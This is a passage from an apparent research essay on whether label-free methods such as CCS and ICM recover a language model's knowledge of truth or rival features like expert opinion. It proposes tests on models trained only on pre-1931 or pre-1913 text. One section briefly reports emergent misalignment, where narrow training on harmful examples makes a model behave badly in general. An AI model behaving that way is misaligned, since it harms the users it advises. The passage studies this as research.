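The search doesn't show that most superhuman knowledge is so accessible, because it considers only linear directions and keeps only what a weaker network can learn. It would miss any knowledge that AlphaZero stores in a more complex form. There is some sign that such knowledge exists. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a language-model-style network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the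 network's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its better play. However, the deeper layers might represent other concepts just as simply, and a probe for human concepts would not find them.

AlphaZero also had an advantage over language models because it learned from who won. An accurate view of a position improved its training score directly, whatever experts would have thought. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting what people write, so an accurate view of a drug helps only to the extent that their text reflects it. The chess result is therefore better evidence about models that learn from real outcomes than about the base models on which researchers usually test CCS and ICM.

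A concept in AlphaZero is a preference for some positions over others, whereas label-free elicitation has to answer questions in words. Connecting those preferences to verbal answers is difficult even in a model that has both. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a study of language models that recommend Go moves and explain them, cites earlier findings that a good move can come with an inaccurate explanation and misused terms. Such a model's truth feature for English sentences may not reflect what it has learned about the position, in which case a probe trained on statements about cracked knuckles could not detect that knowledge.

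## How strong the rival to truth is in current tests

On a question that experts get wrong, a label-free method has to distinguish the truth from expert judgment. Expert judgment is a strong rival because it is right about most questions, covers every subject, and shapes much of the text a model learns from. Researchers have tested methods against several other rivals, including random words, a fictional character's opinion, political leaning and whether a claim sounds true. Most of these are much weaker than expert judgment. A method that mistakes one of them for the truth is unlikely to work on questions that experts get wrong, and even a method that passes these tests might fail on such questions.

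### Why the CCS loss cannot exclude a rival

Burns hoped that few features besides truth would satisfy the CCS loss, which rewards a probe for being confident and for giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Take any rule h that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and define a probe by

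p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h

The two terms of the loss are then

consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always 0. This probe answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters, and no probe can have a lower loss. Ten questions allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of answers, and all of them give the same minimum loss.

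A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe assigns 0.9 and 0.2 to the two halves of a pair. Subtracting each number from one gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The first two numbers add up to 1.1 and the new ones to 0.9, so the consistency term is 0.01 for both pairs. The confidence term changes, because the original formula rewards numbers near 0 but not numbers near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the smallest of p(yes), p(no), 1 − p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which is 0.1 for both pairs. Reversing the answer to any question then leaves the loss unchanged, so for any probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers.

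This is consistent with Burns's example of a probe whose loss can't fall below 0.2 because it tracks only whether a statement mentions an animal, and so gives both halves of a pair the same number. The theorem's probe combines that property with the last word of the statement, giving a high number to "Yes" if the question mentions an animal and to "No" if it doesn't. A linear probe can do this only if the model's activations already contain the combination. The theorem shows that the loss doesn't favor truth, but not that a real network supports these other probes or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues say that depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so they tested it.

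### Random words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues began with film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Label-free methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones without the extra word, but adding it reduced their accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. Two standard methods that ignore consistency, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. The researchers also trained contrast-consistent search (CCS) 50 times from different random starting weights, and a substantial number of the probes identified the word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the activations contained the information about whether a review was positive.

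The effect varied by task and model. When the task was to identify a text's topic, the correct answer often remained more prominent than the added word, and PCA and clustering still found it. A model fine-tuned to follow instructions was also more resistant. A random word has little in common with expert judgment apart from being prominent, so the experiment mainly shows that even a trivial feature can distract a label-free method.

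A more interesting rival is the opinion of a fictional character called Alice. The prompt describes her as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies. It then gives her opinion of the review, again chosen at random, and asks what the model thinks. Label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The activations formed two main groups according to her opinion, each with smaller groups for positive and negative reviews. Chinchilla showed this effect after one statement of the opinion, while the instruction-tuned model needed about five.

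This result may not show that the probe picks up expert opinion instead of the truth, because the prompt states the opinion just before the model answers. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only be detecting whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matches the word at the end of the prompt. Detecting a match wouldn't help find expert opinion on a question where the prompt doesn't mention it.

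In another experiment the model had to infer Alice's answer. The prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and avoiding the word "company". It showed her identifying the topics of short texts correctly, except when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct topic.

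This version of Alice is more like a real expert. Companies made up half of the test but are only one of the dataset's 14 topics, so Alice would be right about 93% of the time if all topics were equally common. However, the prompt ends with a question about what Alice says, so Alice's answer is arguably the correct one to predict. Alice's errors also follow a simple rule stated in the prompt, whereas a model has no such rule for identifying which medical guidelines are wrong.

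Farquhar and colleagues also tried CCS, PCA and clustering on TruthfulQA, without adding a rival. With a plain prompt, Chinchilla's activations showed no visible separation between true and false answers, and accuracy was poor. Accuracy improved when the prompt included instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths, whether it addressed them to the model or to a "Professor Smith". So truth was not the most prominent feature by default, even on a test of misconceptions. The instructions may have made either truth or a careful person's answers more prominent, and both would raise accuracy.

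### When a professor endorses one of the answers

Canavan and colleagues tried a wider range of methods on school mathematics problems, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each item had one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to choose the better one without writing out any reasoning. The researchers added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

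| Added feature | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|
| A sentence reporting that a professor gave this answer | Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Accuracy stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Accuracy stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's endorsement was the most distracting of the three features because a model represents an endorsement more prominently than punctuation or tense. This is bad news for label-free elicitation, since the endorsement was also the feature most like expert judgment. Cluster-Norm, which normalises activations differently to address this kind of problem, did not appreciably improve accuracy. Combining many probes helped with some distracting features but did not solve the problem.

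The professor in this test is only guessing. This matters because a method's deference to the professor shows up as a loss of accuracy only if the professor is less accurate than the method. The next table shows, with invented figures, what happens to a method that is 80% accurate on its own if it follows the professor on a random third of the items or on all of them.

| How often the professor is right | Accuracy if the method follows on a third of items | Accuracy if it always follows |
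|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 85% | 95% |

Deferring to the professor lowers the method's score by 10 points or more in the top row but raises it in the bottom row. There, a researcher would see an improvement and might choose this method over one that ignored the professor. The test works because the professor's opinion is random, but real expert opinion is usually right.

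### Political leaning, and confidence without facts

Canavan and colleagues also used rivals already present in the data. One dataset, LIAR, contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with separate, uncorrelated labels for whether each statement is accurate and whether it leans left or right. Every method tracked leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt was about political leaning, as it should. All except the combinations of PCA probes still did so when the prompt was about accuracy.

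Like expert judgment, political leaning is something the model has to infer from what a statement says. It is also relevant to many subjects. But it predicts accuracy no better than chance on this dataset, so it is a far less reliable rival than expert opinion. An 8-billion-parameter model may also not know whether a politician's claim about a budget is correct, in which case there was little truth in the model for the methods to find.

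A third dataset, of comments from news sites, involved no factual question. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was the method that repeatedly shows a model its own previous labels. Researchers often rely on a prompt's wording to indicate which concept they want, but here the wording usually wasn't enough.

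The researchers then looked at claims with no factual answer. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as that the law should treat gun ownership as a basic liberty, and used the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give firm verdicts on the mathematics and scores near the middle on the opinions. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores)

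where "all scores" is an equal mixture of the two kinds of claim. The result is close to 1 if the opinions all receive nearly the same middling score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every label-free method came in below 0.6, including some that were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. If the two sets have the same average, a value below 0.6 means that the variance of the scores for opinions is more than two thirds of the variance for mathematics. The methods were therefore almost as decisive about gun ownership as about arithmetic.

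Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic and that some methods mainly learned to tell the two datasets apart. The result still weakens Burns's confidence check, because a method can assign high confidence to a claim even when there is no fact for the model to have learned.

### Poems about the sun

ICM did no better than guessing on a task where the poem that counted as better in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the poems, and they gave ICM, running on Llama 70B, only the poems and an instruction to judge which was better.

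A labelling based on the sun would have been perfectly consistent and easy to predict, since a model could probably learn the rule from enough examples. It might therefore have scored well on ICM's measure. But ICM builds on the model's own guesses, which presumably reflected ordinary ideas about good poetry at the start, so nothing steered the search towards a labelling based on the sun.

Wen and colleagues designed the test to be impossible, so it would be unfair to count this result as a defect of ICM. The test is useful here because the likely rival, which ICM apparently could not avoid, is a kind of human judgment, namely what readers would think of a poem's quality. That judgment is much broader than Alice's opinion of a review, and the model has read a lot about what makes poems good.

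ICM may find truth more easily than the preference for the sun, because the word "true" at least points towards truth. But people also use "true" for whatever informed opinion accepts, and truth and informed opinion almost always go together in the training text. If a model mostly connects the word with informed opinion, a truth that no human holds could be as hard for ICM to find as the preference for the sun.

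### Claims that sound true

Another possible rival is whether a claim sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow this or the truth itself. They first showed a model correctly labeled claims that were either obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The labels therefore matched both whether a claim sounded true and whether it was true. They then asked about 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that judged these claims by whether they sound true would get them wrong.

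The researchers repeated the test on versions of the same models saved at different points in pretraining. They used two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus, whose developers have released these intermediate versions. Even after trillions of words of training, the models repeatedly switched between following the truth and following what sounds true, though their accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

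These switches can be very large. In another of the group's tests, the answers to a series of arithmetic problems count upwards (1, 2, 3), and the model must solve the next problem rather than continue the count. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. A single training step barely changed a model's answers, and averaging several saved versions reduced the switching but didn't eliminate it. Larger models followed the intended rule more often.

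Of these tests, the one that sets truth against sounding true is closest in design to the real problem. The two features agree on every example the model learns from and disagree on every test question. Sounding true also applies to any factual claim and is usually a good guide to the truth. But it is a weaker rival than expert judgment. A biologist knows that frogs are amphibians, so a model that simulated biologists would get the frog question right and would appear to have learned to follow the truth.

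The test also gives the model correct labels for its examples, so Wen, Wu and colleagues did not measure what a label-free method would find. Still, their results suggest that such a method's success could depend on when pretraining stopped. A result from one version of a base model might not hold for a version saved a little earlier or later.

### What a Victorian would have believed

If a model represents what people believe separately from what is true, a label-free method could pick out either one. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found good evidence that models do this for the beliefs of past eras. They had language models play 15 historical characters, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and the rest general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they collected false claims that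 contemporaries believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They compared these with false claims on similar topics that people of the time would have rejected.

In the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe could tell falsehoods that people of the era believed from other falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, so the model represented what those people would have accepted. The researchers had also trained a truth probe on 1,600 ordinary statements with correct labels. The two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 means no relation. Past popularity did not raise a false belief's score on the truth probe. The era's false beliefs averaged −1.10 and other falsehoods −0.97, compared with +0.41 for true claims that people of the era also believed.

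Role-play changed what the models said far more than it changed their truth scores. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled these scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then compared three kinds of training. The most drastic, emergent misalignment, trains a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, and the model then behaves badly in general. The researchers tested this model on falsehoods that fit its behavior, including denials of historical atrocities, so its row in the table is only roughly comparable with the others.

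| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score of the relevant falsehoods | Stood by a false claim when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training, a more thorough method of instilling a character | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

After training on sample answers, the model passed as the character in 98% of identity checks but usually gave up the character's false beliefs when someone questioned them. This supports Burns's hope that a model keeps its own view separate from the views it can imitate, though the separation isn't complete. When a prompt told the model to play a character, truth scores fell for every kind of statement, but only about half as far for the era's false beliefs (0.91) as for other falsehoods (1.88).

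However, this study treats what experts believe today as the truth. Llama's training data included the fact that the aether doesn't exist, and the labels for the truth probe came from people who knew the answers. The result therefore shows that Llama separates Victorian opinion from modern opinion. The result would be the same if the "truth feature" were a feature for present-day expert judgment. The researchers trained both probes with labels and did not check which feature a label-free search would find.

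### Copying a supervisor's errors

In 2023, OpenAI found that larger student models copied fewer of their weak supervisors' errors, which is more encouraging for cases where the rival to truth is somebody else's judgment. The researchers measured copying by how often student and supervisor gave the same answer to new questions. The finding was surprising because a larger model has more capacity to learn those errors, and the training rewarded it for doing so.

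A student's accuracy can depend heavily on how often it agrees with its supervisor's wrong answers. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions with two possible answers. A student that agrees with 95% of the supervisor's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones will be right 81.5% of the time. If the student also agrees with 95% of the wrong answers, its accuracy drops to 68%, slightly below the supervisor's.

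Even the large students copied some of their supervisors' errors. When predicting which chatbot response people prefer, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the training examples. They seem to have learned the intended task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. Adding the confidence term to training reduced the copying, mainly on questions where the supervisor was wrong.

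The OpenAI researchers suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty learning another model's errors, which may look nearly random to it. But pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Larger models are generally better at this, so the trend could reverse for human errors.

The original TruthfulQA results showed that trend, but it has since disappeared, perhaps because better models learned more from the published corrections. An error that experts still make has no published correction, so nothing in the text would push a larger model away from it in the same way. The role-play study also suggests that human errors are easy for models to represent, since a linear probe identified the false beliefs of an era with 95% accuracy.

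### How these rivals compare with expert judgment

The table compares the main rivals on how often they are right, what they cover and how prominent they are in a model.

| Rival to the truth | How often it is right | What it covers | How prominent it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | 50% | Prompts that contain it | Often more prominent than the answer |
| An opinion stated in the prompt | 50% | Questions where the prompt states it | More prominent than the answer in several models |
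| Alice's avoidance of "company" | Wrong on one topic out of 14 | One task | Found by almost half of CCS probes |
| Political leaning | No better than chance | Political statements | More prominent than accuracy in an 8-billion-parameter model |
| The ordinary quality of a poem | No better than chance on the sun rule | Poems | Probably very prominent |
| Sounding true | Usually right, but wrong on the test questions | Any factual claim | Changes during pretraining |
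| The beliefs of a past era | Right on many claims, but wrong on those in the main comparison | Subjects that people of the time had views on | Easy to read with labels, untested without them |
| A weak model's labels | Usually right | The task it labels | Large students copy its errors less |
| Present-day expert judgment | Right on most questions | Every subject with experts | Unmeasured, but probably high |

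Only two rivals to truth come close to expert judgment in both accuracy and breadth: how true a claim sounds, and what people believed in a past era. Neither has been tested against truth in a label-free search, and the model's training data includes corrections to both. The rivals that have beaten label-free methods so far are mostly narrow and no more accurate than chance. Those failures count against the methods, but they don't show how the methods would do against a rival that is usually right.

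High accuracy changes the contest, because a method no longer has to choose one feature and ignore the other. Suppose a model represents truth and expert judgment in two separate directions at right angles, and each takes the value +1 or −1 on every question. Call these values t and e. If experts are right 95% of the time and true and false answers are equally common, the correlation between t and e is 0.9. Suppose also that the expert feature is 20% stronger in the activations. PCA, which looks for the direction of greatest variation, will then find a blend of the two:

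score = 0.63t + 0.93e

Where experts are right, the two terms add up to a score of 1.56 or −1.56. Where experts are wrong, the terms partly cancel, leaving a score of 0.30 in the direction of the experts' answer. PCA would therefore give the experts' answer on every question they get wrong, even though their feature is only slightly stronger than the truth feature. If the truth feature were instead 20% stronger than the experts' feature, PCA would get all of those questions right. The two cases would look identical on a misconception testbed where the experts make no mistakes.

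This is a simplified picture, but it suggests that a small difference in salience could decide all the questions that matter. It also suggests that scores on questions experts get wrong would be only about a fifth as large as the others, so unusually weak scores might show where a model disagrees with the experts. But scores would also be weak wherever the model was unsure. Telling the two cases apart would require some questions on which the experts' error can be checked.

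## Models trained on text that ends before the correction

Experts in the past got many questions wrong that we can now answer. These questions are no use for testing a present-day model, because its training data includes the corrections. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), prompting a current model to answer as though its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later. The role-playing Llama that Sturgeon and colleagues studied also kept most of its modern view of what is true. The alternative is to train a new model only on old text.

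Owain Evans, a co-author of TruthfulQA, uses the term "vintage models" in *Vintage Large Language Models* for models trained only on text up to a past date. He wanted to know whether a model trained on text up to 1600 could come up with Newton's laws, or whether one trained on text up to 1989 could come up with the web. Label-free elicitation needs a less ambitious test. A vintage model has been trained on many repetitions of what the experts of its period believed, but not on the later correction. A researcher can pick a question those experts got wrong, run CCS or ICM on it, and see whether the method returns the period belief or the truth.

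In theory, testing a model trained only on text from before a correction is very close to testing for knowledge no human holds. Informed opinion in that text is wrong, and it is as prominent in the model as a large body of text can make it, yet people today can grade the answers because they know the correction. Unlike the experiment that replaced the names of rival theories, this method also hides which theory turned out to be right while keeping the meaning of the words.

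Nobody appears to have published a study that applies a label-free method to such a model. The models are recent, and most are small.

### Talkie, TypewriterLM and their relatives

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released Talkie-1930 in April (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because American works up to that date are now in the public domain. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

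*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters whose training text stops at 1913. Training made about 2.6 passes through a corpus of 54 billion tokens. Almost 98% of the tokens come from books in Harvard's libraries. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13%, although the Harvard books also cover science.

Smaller models include GPT-1900 (3.3 billion parameters) and TimeCapsuleLLM (1.2 billion parameters, trained on London text from 1800 to 1875). Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, so a researcher could compare versions from before and after a given correction.

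Levine and colleagues hoped to release a successor to Talkie at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. It does not appear to have come out, and *Time Machine Experiments*, from September, still lists Talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. So the best available vintage model is weaker than the GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues first tried TruthfulQA on.

The weights of Talkie and TypewriterLM are public, so anyone can record the activations that CCS needs. Benjamin Breen, in *Who does Talkie say it is?*, has already turned individual neurons in Talkie up and down to see how its answer to "Who are you?" changes. Running a truth probe would require no more access to the model than his experiment did.

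### Text from after the cutoff

Leakage is a more serious problem here than in most uses of these models. If the training text includes a later textbook, an expert-error item becomes an ordinary misconception item, and success on it means no more than success on TruthfulQA. Evans thinks that a very low level of leakage is achievable, but that zero is impossible even in principle, because what people keep from the past depends on what they later came to care about.

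Talkie has not quite achieved it. Asked who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws, though Roosevelt took office in 1933. The announcement attributes this answer to the released model in one place and to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in another. According to the announcement, the released model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus for anachronistic phrases.

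Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking each model about 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Under their strict criterion, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. Their relaxed criterion didn't require the year. A Gemini model graded the answers.

| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict / relaxed | Events after the cutoff, strict / relaxed |
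|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 2.9% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% / 6.1% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, better instruction-tuned version | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |

The highest leakage rate under the strict criterion was 0.1%, for TypewriterLM, or about one event out of 1,168. Under the relaxed criterion, the highest was 0.9%, for Talkie, or about nine events out of 1,025.

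These rates may understate how many later events the training text covers, because the models also fail on many events from before their cutoffs. Talkie passed the relaxed criterion on only 53.3% of earlier events. If it passes equally often on the later events that its training text covers, that text covers about 0.9/53.3, or 1.7%, of all later events. The same calculation gives 3% for TypewriterLM.

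The difference between the two versions of Talkie is more worrying. Both had the same pretraining, yet the base version met the strict criterion on 2.9% of earlier events and the tuned version on 34.5%. Most of what the base model had learned evidently did not appear in its answers. A recall test can therefore miss a leaked correction that a label-free method would then reveal. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war, although its makers say the model contains some information about that war.

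Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their likely sources. The fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 probably came from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which leaked into an early version of the model, probably came from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which goes back to 1789. The library catalogue can date a whole series by its first volume, so later volumes passed the filter. Many scientific journals are also long-running series, so a scientific correction could easily have leaked in the same way.

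A low average rate is therefore not enough. A researcher should search the training text for the correction to each misconception tested. It would also help to compare how readily the vintage model and the modern twin predict terms that came into use with the correction, such as "sea-floor spreading" for questions about the movement of continents.

Instruction tuning also introduces modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's replies during this stage, then used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to refine its conversational style. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles. A judge trained on modern science might also reward modern answers. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, limiting its sample replies to words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of function words. For an elicitation test, the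 base models are the safer choice, even though they answer questions badly.

### How much a vintage model can know

Talkie does about as well as its modern twin on language understanding and numeracy but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing the questions nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halves the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest comes from the mix of subjects in the old text and poor scanning.

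All text from 1930 has to be scanned from paper, and conventional character-recognition software turns some pages into gibberish. In controlled experiments, models trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software that uses vision-language models reads the pages better, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts, which the training text is supposed to exclude. Scanning errors presumably do the most harm in tables and figures, where one wrong digit changes the meaning, and a model would often need those to work out something the experts had missed.

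School science is already hard for these models. On the harder part of ARC, a multiple-choice science test for which guessing gives about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of Talkie's size, scored 51.6%. Modern wording may be part of the problem. Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the prose of around 1800, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Statements for a vintage model should therefore be in the style of its period, or the method may fail for reasons unrelated to truth.

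Such a model can go a little beyond its text. Talkie saw some examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places. It then wrote the function that decodes the message, which required changing only a plus sign to a minus. Its other correct programs were single lines or similarly small changes to the examples. Writing the decoder took a real inference, but a much smaller one than overturning a scientific consensus would take.

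### Continental drift in 1930

The test could, for example, ask whether the continents move, an idea most geologists rejected in 1930. The following had been published by each cutoff.

| Date | Publication or event | Before TypewriterLM's cutoff? | Before Talkie's cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Frank Taylor, an American geologist, argues in English that continents have moved | Yes | Yes |
| 1912 and 1915 | Alfred Wegener's first papers and his book, in German | Papers only, and not in English | Yes, but not in English |
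| 1924 | English translation of Wegener's book | No | Yes |
| 1927 | Alexander du Toit's detailed comparison of the rocks of South America and South Africa | No | Yes |
| 1928 | Proceedings of a symposium in New York at which several leading geologists attacked the theory | No | Yes |
| 1931 | Arthur Holmes's full paper on currents inside the Earth that could move continents | No | No |
| 1960s | Evidence from the sea floor persuades most geologists | No | No |

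Talkie's training data could thus include the theory, much of the evidence and the main objections, but not how the debate was settled. Publication dates show only what the corpus could contain, so a researcher would still have to search it for these works or for discussions of them. TypewriterLM is a poor model for this question because its training data could include little about the theory beyond Taylor's proposal.

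The wording matters because a simulated expert of 1930 might well say yes to "South America and Africa were once joined". Many geologists who rejected drift believed that a land bridge or a sunken continent had once connected the two. "South America was once much nearer to Africa than it is now" better separates belief in drift from belief in a lost land connection. Training the CCS probe would also require many other questions in the same style.

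If the question is whether continents move, "No" would be the period belief and "Yes" the truth, but a "Yes" wouldn't establish that the method tracks truth. With only two answers, a guess would be right half the time. Later text might also have leaked into the training data. Or the method might have found a feature for what Wegener's supporters thought, since their arguments were in print.

Theories that were as unpopular as drift in 1930, and are still wrong, can rule out this last explanation. One is Percival Lowell's claim that intelligent beings dug canals on Mars. A method that tracks expert opinion would label both Lowell's and Wegener's claims false, and one that favors bold outsiders would label both true. Only a method that tracks truth, applied to a model that represents it, would label drift true and the canals false. For each of their historical characters, Sturgeon and colleagues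 wrote 120 statements that are true today and 120 that are false, all of which the character would have rejected. Many of these could probably be used for this test after a check against each model's cutoff.

### Truths that nobody had proposed

Continental drift differs from knowledge no human holds because people who believed in it had already written down the truth and argued for it. A method that identified drift as true would have shown that it can choose a correct minority view over the experts' view, which no misconception test can show. That result still would not show that the method can find a truth that appears in no text.

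Discoveries made after the cutoff are closer to knowledge no human holds. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether a model can arrive at them, and give as examples Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier. For elicitation, the model only needs to judge a statement of the idea correctly, not come up with it unprompted.

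It is hard to be sure that nobody had proposed something. Turing's paper proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of a standard system of logic, whether it is provable. David Hilbert, the most influential mathematician of the time, had hoped for such a procedure, but the mathematician G. H. Hardy remarked in the journal *Mind* in 1929 that of course none exists. Hardy had no proof, but the correct answer was in print, in English, before Talkie's cutoff, so the question belongs with continental drift rather than with expert errors whose correction was still unwritten.

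Nuclear fission is a better candidate. In 1927 Francis Aston published precise measurements of atomic masses. On the scale then in use, an atom of mercury-200 weighed almost exactly 200 units, while atoms of about half that size weighed roughly 0.07% less than a whole number. Two halves would therefore weigh

2 × 100 × (1 − 0.0007) = 199.86

or about 0.14 units less than the whole. By Einstein's E = mc², splitting the nucleus should release the difference as energy. Everything needed for this was in print by 1930, but historians usually credit Ida Noddack, in 1934, with first suggesting that a heavy nucleus might break into large pieces.

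However, a good physicist of 1930 could have done this calculation if asked, so a method that simulated such a physicist would also return the truth. The best test items would be ones that a weak model can infer but that experts got wrong even after careful thought. There can't be many of these, because when experts made such mistakes, usually either the published evidence was not enough to infer the truth or someone had already proposed it, as Wegener had proposed continental drift.

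### Absent knowledge and failed elicitation

When a method returns the period belief, the model may not hold the truth, in which case no method could have done better. Wen and colleagues could interpret their failure on poems about the sun because they had designed the preference to be unknowable. But nobody knows in advance which truths a vintage model has inferred.

How much this weakens the test depends on h, the probability that the model holds the truth on the question. Give even odds beforehand that a method tracks truth or reports expert opinion. If it tracks truth, it returns the period belief only when the model doesn't hold the truth, and if it reports expert opinion, it always does. After it returns the period belief, the probability that it tracks truth is

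(1 − h) / (2 − h)

| Probability that the model holds the truth | Probability that the method tracks truth, after it returns the period belief |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |

For a model as weak as Talkie, the top row probably applies to most questions, and we learn almost nothing from a failure in that row.

The modern twin is the easiest control. If the method can't find the truth about continental drift in the twin, which was presumably trained on the correction, then the method or the wording is at fault. If it succeeds on the twin and fails on Talkie, the result is still ambiguous, because the twin has the knowledge and was also trained on text by experts who accept continental drift.

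A probe trained on correct labels would be more informative. Researchers know the answers to these questions today, so they could train one on Talkie's activations for expert errors in medicine and chemistry, then test it on geology. If this probe identifies the correct answers where CCS returns the period belief, Talkie encoded the truth and CCS failed to elicit it. The test set would also need false claims that experts rejected, such as Martian canals, because otherwise a probe could pass by favouring whatever the experts rejected. If the labelled probe fails too, Talkie probably doesn't encode the truth, though it might store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

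Another control avoids asking for a verdict at all. A model that holds a truth in usable form should predict its consequences. Take a geological survey from after 1930 that found the same sequence of rocks on both sides of the South Atlantic, and write a second version that reports unrelated rocks instead. The model's advantage on this pair is

log P(true report) − log P(altered report)

If the advantage is positive across many such pairs, and larger than for pairs of coasts that were never close, the model is using something like continental drift. If a label-free method still returns "No" in that case, the elicitation has failed.

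Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, came nearest to doing this with an old-text model. They trained a 318-million-parameter model on Classical Chinese and measured its perplexity, which is higher for text the model assigns a lower probability. Perplexity averaged 31.3 for 92 real historical events and 74.7 for 92 invented ones, so the model distinguished them. But it used phrases such as "I do not know" less often in answers to unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than in answers to familiar ones (8.3%), because ministers in the old texts profess ignorance out of politeness before giving confident advice.

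This supports the general idea that a model's predictions can reveal knowledge that its statements don't. But the researchers compared things that had happened, which the old texts describe, with things that hadn't. Applying the same measure directly to the claim that continents move would probably favour the experts of 1930, because their view fills more of the text. The measure has to be applied to later observations, which those experts had not written about.

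Researchers could then score a label-free method only on questions that pass one of these controls. With today's vintage models, most questions would probably fail. Larger models would help, but the supply of old text limits their size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Evans suggests either having a weaker vintage model paraphrase the old text to produce more of it, which would add no modern knowledge, or choosing a much later cutoff, for which far more text survives.

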